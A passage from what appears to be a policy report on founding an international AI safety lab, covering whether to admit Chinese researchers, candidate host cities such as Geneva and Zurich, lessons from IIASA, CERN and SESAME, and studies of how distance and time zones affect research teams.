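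This is awkward for a safety lab, because much of its work would be evaluating new models. But the risk also depends on what the lab plans to publish. If an interpretability paper will be published next month, a Chinese co-author gives Beijing little that it would not soon have anyway. The extra risk comes from what the co-author learns that the paper leaves out, such as unreleased weights or a company's training methods. American researchers already write more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country, and have done so since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The sceptics' argument is persuasive for work on dangerous capabilities and secret models, but it gives little reason to exclude Chinese scientists from the rest of the lab's work.

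### How other institutions have treated rivals

Because of the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's member states let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access. Access depended on a person's employer, so Russian citizens who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental organisation near Moscow, despite Ukraine's objections.

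The break was slow and costly, and other members had to cover work that Russia had promised for the collider's upgrade. For about a year, the big experiments also held back journal papers because their members could not agree on how to list Russian institutes. A safety lab could avoid some of this by deciding at the start what will happen to staff, data and authorship if one member attacks another.

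ITER kept Russia as a member, alongside China and the United States, after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia shipped a giant magnet coil to France during the first winter of the war. But ITER's members would find it hard to remove one another, because each builds parts of the reactor that the others would struggle to replace, and the treaty has no procedure for expelling anyone. Members of a safety lab would mostly contribute money and people, so they could push out a rival much more easily.

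Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, which Congress attaches to NASA's budget, has forbidden the agency to spend money on bilateral work with China unless it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that there is no risk of leaking technology. The amendment does not bar multilateral projects, and in 2023 NASA used the certification procedure to let American researchers apply for Chinese moon samples. In practice, though, the restriction has reached beyond bilateral projects. In 2013 organisers of a conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese astronomers, including some who worked at American universities. NASA reversed the decision after other astronomers threatened a boycott, but in September 2025 it barred Chinese citizens with American visas from its buildings and networks. China has meanwhile built its own space station, which shows that exclusion need not stop a determined rival, although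 China might have built the station faster with American help.

SESAME, a research centre near Amman in Jordan, has the members most hostile to one another. They include Iran, Israel, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority, some of which do not recognise each other. The centre produces intense X-rays for studying materials, living cells and archaeological finds. In 2010 assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved in the project, and sanctions later blocked Iran's payments, but SESAME still opened in 2017. Its success suggests that rival states can work together on open science, but it holds nothing as valuable to a spy as the weights of a frontier model.

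### Ways to admit them, and where each breaks

A lab could vet people individually instead of excluding a nationality. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose this for American AI companies, with checks that match the risk of each post. Suppose that 100 Chinese researchers apply, one of whom intends to steal, and that vetting catches four thieves in five but wrongly rejects a tenth of honest applicants. It would turn away about ten honest people, with a one-in-five chance of missing the thief. A nationality bar would turn away all 99 honest people and do nothing about a thief with another passport. (The rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

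Vetting people before they are hired works badly against pressure that begins afterwards. Cotton and Lee point to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to assist the intelligence services. Many researchers also have parents in China whom officials could threaten. The lab would need to repeat its checks and limit how much any one employee could take, whatever their nationality. It would also have to decide who does the vetting. If China were a member, it would probably object to the host country's security service investigating scientists China had nominated.

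Another design is to divide the lab into zones. Everyone could work on open models and shared tools, while a smaller group with additional clearance handled the models that companies lend in confidence. This keeps most of the lab open and lets the companies see exactly who has access to their models. The design fails if the best research happens in the restricted zone, because Chinese staff would then be second-class colleagues and the able ones would leave. It is also hard to keep informal conversations from crossing between zones, and an American lab might need a deemed-export licence if staff shared controlled technical information with a Chinese colleague.

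A lab can avoid most of this by working only on topics it can publish. Verification, protocols and interpretability of open models would all qualify, and every member state could send people. But the lab could not test the newest closed models before release, except perhaps through an API.

Short visiting posts are better suited to planning joint work than to doing it, because they have some of the worst legal problems. Proclamation 10043 covers exchange visas, and short-term visitors don't qualify for the American export exemption for permanent staff or for Swiss family permits. Senior Chinese visitors may also need permission to leave China.

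Paired teams can work together without crossing a border. One team works in China and another at the lab, each on models it can lawfully use, and they agree on methods and compare results. In a similar arrangement in 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying a treaty. Neither AI team can be sure that the other has reported honestly unless each lets the other repeat some of its tests. Under the American restrictions, a team with NSF money could not work with a listed Chinese university, but a team in Zurich or Singapore with its own funding could, provided that it shared nothing under American control.

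A lab can combine these designs. A lab whose members include China could employ Chinese scientists on open topics and use paired teams to evaluate each country's closed models. A lab of American allies that needs to keep model weights secret could use zones and individual vetting, which would at least let it hire many of the Chinese-trained researchers who already live abroad.

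## Host cities that both the United States and China could accept

Switzerland comes closest to being a host that both the United States and China could accept, but even a Swiss lab would depend on American chips.

The two governments are talking about AI safety, though a joint lab would require much more of them than talks do. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start new talks on the subject (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They held a dialogue that September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

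### Four tests of neutrality

The lab's host country should have no military alliance with either the United States or China, and should let nationals of both take long-term jobs. Neither power should be able to stop the lab's work by cutting off its computing or funding. The host should also have a record of receiving both sides, preferably when they were on bad terms. These conditions go beyond legal neutrality, which means staying out of other countries' wars.

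The table applies these tests to the three candidate cities that both countries seem most likely to accept, and to Geneva and Vienna, which already host many international organisations.

| City | Military ties | Entry for both sides' staff | Computing | Record as host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva or Zurich | No alliance | Yes, and easily if the lab has special legal status | American chips | UN bodies, CERN, US–China talks |
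| Vienna | No alliance, but in the EU | Yes | American chips | International Atomic Energy Agency, Iran nuclear talks |
| Singapore | No alliance, but US forces use its bases | Yes | American chips, which need an export licence | Trump–Kim summit, 2018 |
| London | NATO ally of the US | Extra checks for many Chinese researchers | American chips | First AI Safety Summit, 2023 |

London fails the first test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham nevertheless presents Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both the US and China on board.

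A country allied with one side can still act as a broker if the other side finds it useful. China signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and American and Chinese officials held trade talks in London in June 2025. But the summit lasted two days, while Chinese staff at a London lab would live for years under the security laws of an American ally. Beijing would also have to assume that Britain would side with Washington in a crisis.

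Singapore is a stronger candidate. It trains with both countries' armed forces, though only the Americans have regular use of its bases. In April 2025 it brought together about 100 researchers and officials, including some from American AI companies and Chinese universities, to agree on priorities for safety research. The Singapore Consensus that resulted divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It shows that experts from both countries can agree on a research agenda in Singapore, although nobody had to fund the research or share a model.

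Austria has been neutral since 1955. The United States and China both belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, and both helped negotiate the 2015 Iran nuclear deal there. But Austria applies EU sanctions, and Vienna has a much smaller AI research community than Zurich.

Switzerland has the most relevant recent record. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and returned for trade talks a year later. In July 2026 the city hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Geneva will also host the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025 (Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva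 AI Summit 2027* (2026)).

Switzerland also supports the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which gives researchers, governments and international organisations access to computing and expertise for AI projects that serve the public. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a way for these users to build and run AI systems on their own terms. According to ETH Zurich (2024), its founding members include the two Swiss federal universities, the national supercomputing centre, a Finnish computing centre, a European research network and Data Science Africa, but no American or Chinese institution. A safety lab could use ICAIN's computers and contacts, but the network is no evidence that the United States and China would join a Swiss institution together.

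A lab could have its legal seat and council meetings in Geneva, near the diplomats, and most of its staff in Zurich, where the machine-learning researchers are. The two cities are under three hours apart by train.

### The Cold War institute near Vienna

American and Soviet scientists had a similar problem in the 1960s. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an East–West research centre as one of several ways to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. This led to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), founded in October 1972 by scientific academies and similar bodies from 12 countries. It used mathematical models to study problems both sides shared, such as energy supply and pollution.

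The choice of site took five years. McDonald's *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998) reports that the Americans preferred London or Paris because they thought Vienna had too few researchers. Vienna ranked very low when they asked American academics where they would be willing to work. The Soviets liked Vienna for its neutrality, low cost of living and other international organisations, and for the buildings and tax treatment that Austria offered.

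In 1969 the negotiators agreed informally on an American director, a Soviet chairman and a British site. The first director, Howard Raiffa, later recalled that Britain dropped out after it expelled about a hundred Soviet diplomats. That can't be the whole explanation, because the expulsions came in September 1971 and McDonald found the Soviets pressing for Vienna again in May 1970.

France then offered a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau. Raiffa remembered that the institute would not have been allowed to put up blackboards or install computers in the historic building. France withdrew it as the estimated renovation cost rose, but kept trying to make a better offer. Austria offered a dilapidated palace at Laxenburg, 15 kilometres from Vienna. It was cheaper, and Austria could exempt the institute from tax without a treaty between governments. France needed such a treaty, which neither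 the United States nor West Germany would sign alongside East Germany, a state they did not recognise. Austria won a divided vote in September 1972.

Neutrality kept Vienna in the contest to host the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), but the city won because of Austria's financial and legal terms. A lab founded today might face a dispute over Taiwan's participation, which a foundation could handle more easily than a treaty body. Switzerland could do roughly what Austria did for IIASA by giving an AI lab the special status it grants some foundations.

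Raiffa recruited George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, and the economist Tjalling Koopmans to IIASA, despite fears that good people would refuse to come. He doubted that strong Western researchers would stay permanently, so he offered fixed-term contracts, and an American fund topped up some salaries. IIASA shows that a neutral city outside the main research centres can attract eminent people for a year or two, but a lab that needed them for longer might find recruiting harder.

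IIASA produced joint research. The American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin met there in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together before they left. In 1978 the institute held an early conference on climate change, and IIASA says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later copied its approach. McDonald considers the institute a success both as a bridge and as a research centre, though he worked there. But he found little evidence that the mutual understanding its scientists gained systematically influenced their governments' policies.

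IIASA did no confidential research, a safeguard that an AI lab holding secret model weights could not copy. The institute had nothing secret to steal, and Raiffa never locked his office. Even so, in 1981 a British magazine accused a Soviet official there of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, but resigned and went home.

### How the Americans stopped paying

In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting the international science budget, and the National Science Foundation decided to end its funding for IIASA. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration then removed it again and added national security to its reasons. In March 1982 the president's science adviser also cited Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. According to McDonald, it is still disputed whether the classified evidence of Soviet misuse justified removing the funding.

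The National Academy of Sciences left at the end of that year. IIASA was not a treaty body, so a private society, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, could take over the American membership. The society raised $1.15 million for 1983, 57 percent of what it owed. Britain's Royal Society also left, and the Soviet Union nearly did. The US government resumed full funding only in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. The American and Russian national academies still belong to IIASA, even after the invasion of Ukraine (National Academies' *U.S. Committee for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*; IIASA).

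A treaty would not have guaranteed the money. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on withdrawing the United States from 66 international organisations. One was the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research (2026), a treaty body that the country had supported since 1992. Any member can leave it with six months' notice.

Founders can limit the damage from either power leaving by capping each one's share of the budget. IIASA's original plan had the United States and the Soviet Union each paying a third. A lab that copied this plan with an annual budget of £66 million, the same as the UK AI Security Institute's, would lose £22 million a year if either power left. If each paid only a tenth, the loss would be £6.6 million a year, and a reserve of about £13 million would cover it for two years. Smaller members would have to pay more, but they would also be harder to bully.

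### Sanctions, chips and distance

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Later that year Russia refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. The Chinese government could reasonably wonder what Switzerland would do in a war over Taiwan.

Switzerland sanctioned Russia, but it did not copy the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights in Xinjiang, and China has kept using Geneva for talks with the Americans. Another host would not clearly be better, since Austria and Britain also sanctioned Russia, as did Singapore, which was unusual for a country in its region. The founders could ask for a clause that let the lab keep employing and paying members' nationals whatever sanctions Switzerland adopted. Switzerland might refuse, but it would be useful to know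 that before signing.

Dependence on American technology is a more serious problem. Ibrahim (2026), in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, asks whether a country that relies on the two powers for AI and cloud computing can still be neutral. The American company Nvidia designs the GH200 processors in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 of them, according to the Swiss AI Initiative. Singapore is in a weaker position because the United States requires a licence for chips sent there.

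A lab could buy several years' supply of chips in advance. The United States could still block repairs and replacements, but it could not easily take back chips already in a Swiss data centre. Chinese chips would be a risky backup, because in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere might break American export rules. China has no comparable power over the lab's computing, which gives it a reason to hesitate about joining.

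The best protection would be an American promise, in the founding documents, to license the lab's equipment. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might demand an exemption for IIASA from the American embargo on computer exports. The American negotiators ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not pursue it. Chips matter far more to an AI lab than computers did to IIASA, so China's negotiators should press for the promise.

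Neutral cities are also far from most of the companies whose models the lab would study. Zurich is less isolated than Vienna because AI companies have offices there. Its time zone also lets staff speak to both Beijing and San Francisco on the same working day. In winter, 9 a.m. in Zurich is 4 p.m. in Beijing, and 5 p.m. in Zurich is 8 a.m. in San Francisco. Distance matters less to a lab with China as a member, since companies would probably not lend it their secret models even if it were nearby.

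### Twin sites, a rotating seat, or allies first

The founders could instead open one site in each camp, for example in London and Shanghai, with a small secretariat in Geneva. The paired teams, each testing its own side's closed models, would then become a permanent institution. Neither government could cut off the other site's computing, and if one site closed, the other would survive. But each government would control its own site and have a stake in the results. Unless each site let the other repeat some of its tests, the two would in effect be separate national institutes.

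In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its seat in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Brazil, but not the United States, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system and reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. Its purpose is cooperation and governance, so it would not compete directly with a research lab. But it gives China another place to put its money and diplomatic effort, and a reason to prefer a twin site in Shanghai to a single site in Switzerland.

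Moving between host cities suits conferences much better than laboratories. The AI summits have moved from Britain to South Korea, France and India, and will go to Switzerland in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028. A lab that moved every few years would need a new headquarters agreement each time, and its researchers' partners would need new jobs. It would be much easier to rotate the posts of director and chairman between countries, or to split them between the two powers, as IIASA did.

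The last option is for allied states to start the lab and invite China later, so that work could begin before Washington and Beijing agree. This fits what some governments are already doing. Britain said in April 2026 that it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to advance such cooperation.

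In 1968, a crisis over Berlin kept the Soviets away from a planning meeting for IIASA, and the planners considered starting without them. Raiffa recalled deciding that nobody would take such an institute seriously. An AI safety lab's research would be useful even if China never joined, whereas an East–West institute without the East would have had much less purpose. But if China joined later, it would be asked to accept rules, staff and a research agenda that American allies had already chosen. To keep the offer of membership credible, the founders should write the terms of entry into the first agreement, leave some senior posts open to later members, and keep any secret American models in a separate branch that could close or leave the lab before China joined.

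## How distance affects the output of research teams

Splitting a research team between cities probably makes it slightly less likely to produce original work, and seems to slow the training of junior staff. Neither effect looks large enough to rule out a lab with branches, which could hire people who would never move to its main site. The size of these effects depends on the kind of distance, and arguments about remote work often treat three kinds as one.

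Founders can learn very little about running a lab on three continents from a successful trial of working from home. Someone who works from home two days a week still shares an office with their team on the other three. People at offices in London and Paris may rarely be in the same room, but they can call each other at almost any point in the working day and meet for the price of a train ticket. A team split between San Francisco and Singapore has trouble even finding an hour to talk.

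### Do distant teams make fewer breakthroughs?

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), the largest study, compares teams in one city with teams in several. It covers 20 million research papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020, and is a preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2023. It defines a team as onsite if all its members were in the same city, which would include two people working from home at opposite ends of London.

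To separate breakthroughs from routine work, they used a disruption score, which depends on how later papers cite a paper. If later researchers cite it without citing the older work it drew on, it has presumably replaced that work. The score is

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c the number that cite only its references. If a is 30, b is 10 and c is 60, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while a 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson also worked on, scores −0.017.

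Among onsite teams, 28 percent of papers scored above zero, compared with 22 percent among teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, the share fell from 67 to 55 percent. But remote teams also differ from onsite ones in size, field and period. When Lin and colleagues controlled for these factors and for lasting differences between individual researchers, the gap narrowed to 20.4 against 19.5 percent for papers and 58.2 against 56.5 percent for patents. On those figures, a lab that published 100 papers a year would have about one fewer with a positive score if it split all its teams between cities. A positive score is weak evidence of a breakthrough, since about a fifth of all papers have one.

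The study's evidence on how teams divide the work is more worrying. Some journals make authors state what each contributed. Lin and colleagues collected these statements for 89,575 papers and found 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63 percent of their onsite papers but only 51 percent of their remote ones, while their share of the experimental work hardly changed. In remote teams, but not in onsite ones, two authors were also less likely to develop an idea together if one was much more cited than the other.

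A junior researcher at a branch might therefore spend more time carrying out other people's ideas. But distance may not be the cause. Scientists often join a distant project because somebody there already has an idea and needs their particular skill. The statements also come from only four journals, and the main analysis leaves out conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work.

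### The dispute over the disruption score

If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that such records led to a well-known claim that science has become less disruptive since the 1940s. When they removed these records, the decline vanished for papers and shrank for patents. They also looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 had references the database had missed.

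*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original claim, arguing that the decline remains after adjusting for papers with no recorded references. However, it estimates that having no recorded references raises a paper's disruptiveness score by 0.69, which is a severe distortion.

Critics have also pointed out that reference lists have grown. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) notes that a longer list is more likely to include a very famous paper. Everyone who cites that paper adds to c, which pulls the score towards zero. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that other changes in how researchers cite can look like a decline in originality.

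This dispute is about change over time, and the distance study controlled for time period. A larger c also can't turn a positive score negative, and Lin and colleagues mostly counted whether scores were above zero. Missing references are a stronger objection. The papers in the distance study came from the Microsoft Academic Graph database. In a dataset that grew out of it, Holst and colleagues found that 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers (22 percent) had a perfect score, and 97 percent of those had no recorded references. That 22 percent is close to the share of papers that the distance study counts as disruptive, which is a concern because the study's definition of the score doesn't mention removing such records. If onsite teams' papers are more likely to lack reference data, perhaps because more of them appear in small local journals, then some of the gap between onsite and remote teams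 comes from missing data.

Lin and colleagues also checked which papers introduced new scientific terms, a measure that avoids this problem, and found the same pattern. The direction of their result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

### Has better software removed the penalty?

In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) used the same database but compared each team with itself, following groups with exactly the same authors as they went from one institution to more than one. They counted a paper as disruptive if its score was in the top tenth. From 1961 to 2020, a team was 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work when it was split, and more than 2 points less likely by the fourth year after a split. This is a noticeable loss, since the average chance was only about 10 percent.

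The penalty was clear in every period up to 2010, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the 2010s as a whole, and after 2015 split teams did better. Chen and colleagues credit tools such as Zoom, Google Drive and Slack, which all appeared in the early 2010s. In support of this, they found that splitting did less harm when the authors' countries had better broadband.

Frey worked on both studies, yet Lin and colleagues found a penalty in all periods. The results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues treat two universities in the same city as separate places, while Lin and colleagues do not. Only 13 percent of the teams in *Disrupting Science* published in more than one year, so the before-and-after comparison leaves out most research groups. Papers from after 2015 have also had less time to collect the citations on which the score depends. The reversal is therefore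 weak evidence that distance now helps, but it does suggest that an average over sixty years, most of them without video calls, overstates what a new lab would lose from distance.

### Meeting colleagues and having ideas

Researchers usually choose whom to work with and where, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The Jussieu science campus in Paris came close to providing an experiment when it began removing asbestos from its buildings in 1997. It moved its labs in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little regard to what the scientists wanted. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 publications to study what happened to pairs of labs that the moves brought together or separated.

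Labs that the moves placed in the same building became 3.5 times as likely to publish together. Joint papers from labs in the same building were also more likely to be among the most cited quarter. Labs that the moves separated did not collaborate significantly less than before, though their research topics gradually became less similar.

The average distance between two labs was only 170 metres, so separated colleagues could still meet for lunch, unlike colleagues in London and Singapore. Only 0.4 percent of lab pairs published together in a given year, so even 3.5 times as many is still a small number.

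In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy draws on this study to argue that being physically close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for continuing one. In 2008, Cummings and Kiesler studied 3,911 pairs of collaborators on American research projects and also found that distance did less harm to pairs who had worked together before, according to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. A lab could therefore have new staff spend their first few months at the main site before they join a branch, if their visas allow it.

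Working from home seems to weaken links between teams in particular. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, examines Microsoft, which sent its staff home in March 2020. It covers about 61,000 American employees from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*. Some employees had worked from home all along, so any change in their habits presumably came from the pandemic itself. Yang and colleagues subtracted that change from the change among former office workers to estimate the effect of working from home.

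"The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers" found that remote work cut the share of collaboration time that people spent with contacts in other groups by about a quarter. Staff also added fewer new collaborators. Much of the change came from having colleagues who worked remotely, so someone who returned to the office while colleagues stayed home would not fully reverse it. But the study covers only the first few months of the Covid-19 pandemic, and it tracks people's calls and messages, not the quality of their work.

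Brucks and Levav (2022) tested whether people have fewer ideas over video. They put 602 people into random pairs and asked them to think of creative uses for a product, either in the same room or on a video call. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reports that the video pairs produced significantly fewer ideas. These pairs also spent more time looking at each other and less time looking around the room, which may have narrowed their thinking. The result was similar when the researchers asked nearly 1,500 telecommunications engineers in five countries to propose new products for their company.

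Pairs on video were no worse at picking their best idea, and the ideas the engineers finally submitted were equally good in both groups. The experiment concerns a single meeting between two people, whereas a research team has months to think and can save its brainstorming for the weeks when everyone is in the same city.

### Feedback for junior staff

An international lab would probably have to train many machine-learning researchers in safety, so it needs to know how distance affects learning. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) provides the best evidence, from software engineers at a large American online retailer between 2019 and 2024. Colleagues had to review and comment on code before it went live. Some teams sat together, while others were split between buildings or cities. When the pandemic closed the offices, all the teams became equally distant.

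Emanuel and colleagues compared how the different teams changed, and estimate that sitting near teammates raised the number of comments on an engineer's code by 18 percent. New and young engineers gained most. Women also lost more than men when apart from their team, partly because they then asked fewer people for feedback.

Teams split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart lost as much feedback as teams split between states. When even a single remote recruit joined a team that had sat together, the original members gave each other much less feedback, although they still had neighbouring desks. The team had moved its meetings online so that the new person could attend. A lab that lets each team include one or two people from another branch might therefore end up with no team that really works in person.

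After the firm called staff back to the office three days a week, engineers whose teammates were in the same office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. Such bugs appeared in 3.5 percent of changes on average. Earlier experience on a team that sat together continued to help engineers write better code after everyone began working from home.

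Senior engineers wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues, presumably because they spent more time helping them. A lab of experienced researchers could therefore lose little by working remotely, or even gain in the short run. The retailer hired older engineers while its offices were closed and went back to younger ones when the offices reopened. A remote safety lab that also favored experienced hires would be competing for experienced safety researchers, who are scarce.

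The study is a limited guide to research because it covers one company, and because comments on a retailer's website code differ from a supervisor's advice on which experiment to run.

### Several institutions on one project

A lab whose founders build its branches out of existing universities may be harder to coordinate. Cummings and Kiesler studied 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose leaders came from more universities had worse coordination and reported fewer good outcomes, according to NESCent's collection of abstracts. Mixing disciplines did not have these effects. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped slightly.

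A larger study, of 491 projects, helps to explain why. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) found that projects with more universities did less coordination, such as dividing up tasks clearly, and that this accounted for their poorer results in new knowledge, tools and trained students.

The 2005 result relies on researchers' reports about their own projects, and both studies predate most of today's software. They also don't separate the effects of distance from those of bureaucracy. Two universities have separate budgets, contracts and promotion committees however close they are. A lab with one director and one budget would avoid some of these problems, so the studies are stronger evidence against a loose network of universities than against a single institution with branches.

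### Keeping staff and reaching more of them

The strongest evidence for flexible work is about retention. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Staff with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in every day.

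Over the six months, 7.2 percent of the office group quit, compared with 4.8 percent of the hybrid group. In a lab of 200 people, the same difference would mean about five fewer departures every six months. Most of the reduction came from non-managers, women and people with long commutes. The study found no harm to promotions, the amount of code engineers wrote, or performance reviews over two years.

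This result fits fairly well with the study of feedback, though the two seem to conflict. Trip.com's teams sat at shared desks and could all be there on the same three days, so nobody joined as the one permanently distant colleague. The trial supports letting a lab's staff work from home two days a week. It doesn't test fully remote work or branches, and the plausible effects on quitting range from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

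The main benefit of branch offices and remote work is access to more recruits. On the 2025 count of technical safety staff, a lab with one office in London could hire from about 120 people without asking anyone to move. Adding an office in San Francisco would raise that to about 380, and a fully remote lab could in principle hire from all 600. These figures don't measure how many people would want the job. Still, for a control team that needs people from a very small group, an extra office could easily matter more than a drop of one percentage point in the share of disruptive papers.

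Working remotely also lets researchers find better-matched partners. Lin and colleagues found that 36 percent of remote teams combined different disciplines, compared with 29 percent of onsite teams, and that papers by more distant teams received more citations. However, Chen and colleagues found that when the same team split up, its citations fell by 6 percent. More distant teams probably get more citations because people only take the trouble to work with someone far away when the project is promising. A lab would get that benefit if its researchers chose their distant partners, but probably not if managers assigned people to teams to keep the branches equally busy.

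### Office hours in San Francisco, London and Singapore

Time zones cause a problem that better video calls can't solve. If two sites keep the same local hours,

shared hours = length of the working day − time difference

or zero if the difference is longer than the day. The time difference here is the shorter way round the clock, so it never exceeds 12 hours.

In winter, San Francisco is eight hours behind London, and Singapore is eight hours ahead. If all three sites work from nine to five, their hours never overlap, because each site starts just as another finishes. The table assumes that everyone works until six.

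| Sites | Shared hours a day in winter | Shared hours a day in summer |
|---|---|---|
| London and Zurich | 8 | 8 |
| San Francisco and Montreal | 6 | 6 |
| London and Montreal | 4 | 4 |
| London and Singapore | 1 | 2 |
| San Francisco and London | 1 | 1 |
| San Francisco and Singapore | 1 | 0 |
| San Francisco, London and Singapore | 0 | 0 |

In winter, San Francisco and Singapore share only one working hour a day, and only four days a week, because Friday evening in California is Saturday morning in Singapore. The least bad time for a winter call between all three sites is 6 a.m. in San Francisco, 2 p.m. in London and 10 p.m. in Singapore. If the sites took turns, each would have a meeting at a comfortable hour one week in three.

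A lab with three sites in widely spaced time zones could watch an AI agent through a long experiment without anyone working nights, because each site could hand over to the next. But in ordinary research, a question that needs some discussion between sites can take days to settle.

The evidence that working across time zones makes research less original is weak. In Lin and colleagues' figures, 28 percent of papers by onsite teams had a positive disruption score, compared with 24 percent for remote teams within one time zone and 22 percent for teams that crossed zones. Most of the drop was therefore between onsite teams and remote teams in the same time zone. For patents, the drop was the same size at each step. Allowing for other differences removed most of the overall gap, so these raw figures can't show how much less original a Singapore branch's work would be than a Paris branch's.

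Founders who want branches could reduce the problem by keeping each project within sites whose working hours overlap by at least half a day. London, Paris and Zurich could work almost as one office, and Montreal could share projects with either Europe or California. A Singapore branch would do best with its own projects and senior staff.

### When AI agents write the code

None of these studies covers teams in which AI agents do most of the programming. The newest data, from the American retailer, end in mid-2024. The results on code review are the most likely to be out of date, because a junior researcher in any city can now ask an agent to check their code at any hour. They may therefore lose less of this kind of help by working far from colleagues than the retailer's engineers did.

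Results about choosing what to work on should remain more relevant if agents take over much of the coding and running of experiments, because people would then spend more of their time deciding which questions to ask and whether to believe the answers. Lin and colleagues found that remote collaborators took less part in conceiving research, while their share of the experimental work stayed about the same. By taking over experimental work, which distant teams already do well, agents could leave people with the tasks that these teams do badly.

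Faster work also increases the share of time spent waiting. Suppose a researcher spends five days on an experiment, then waits a day for comments from a colleague eight time zones away. Waiting takes up a sixth of the total. If agents cut the experiment to half a day, waiting takes up two-thirds. The researcher could start something else in the meantime, or ask an agent for comments, but a lab that needs a person's judgement before each next step would lose a larger share of its time to the time difference than any team in these studies did.

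Training is the hardest part to predict. The retailer's junior engineers learned by writing code and having more experienced people explain what was wrong with it. If AI agents write the code, juniors will get less of that practice wherever they work, and may depend more on hearing senior colleagues explain their reasoning. The studies of feedback and of joint ideas both suggest that these conversations happen less often at a distance.

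## Single campus, hub with branches, or network: how existing institutions are organised

Research institutions with several sites mostly handle distance by limiting how much the sites depend on each other. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) gives each site its own field, and the SKA Observatory keeps its headquarters on a different continent from its telescopes. Looser networks leave researchers in their universities, which is cheap, but nobody has the power to direct them. If a safety lab needs branches, EMBL is the closest model.

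| Institution | Sites | Who controls the main budget | Who employs the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBL | Heidelberg and five others | A council of member states | EMBL |
| SKA Observatory | Headquarters in England, telescopes in South Africa and Australia | A council of member states | The observatory and its national partners |
| ELLIS | More than 40 university units and two institutes | Each unit or institute | Universities and the institutes |
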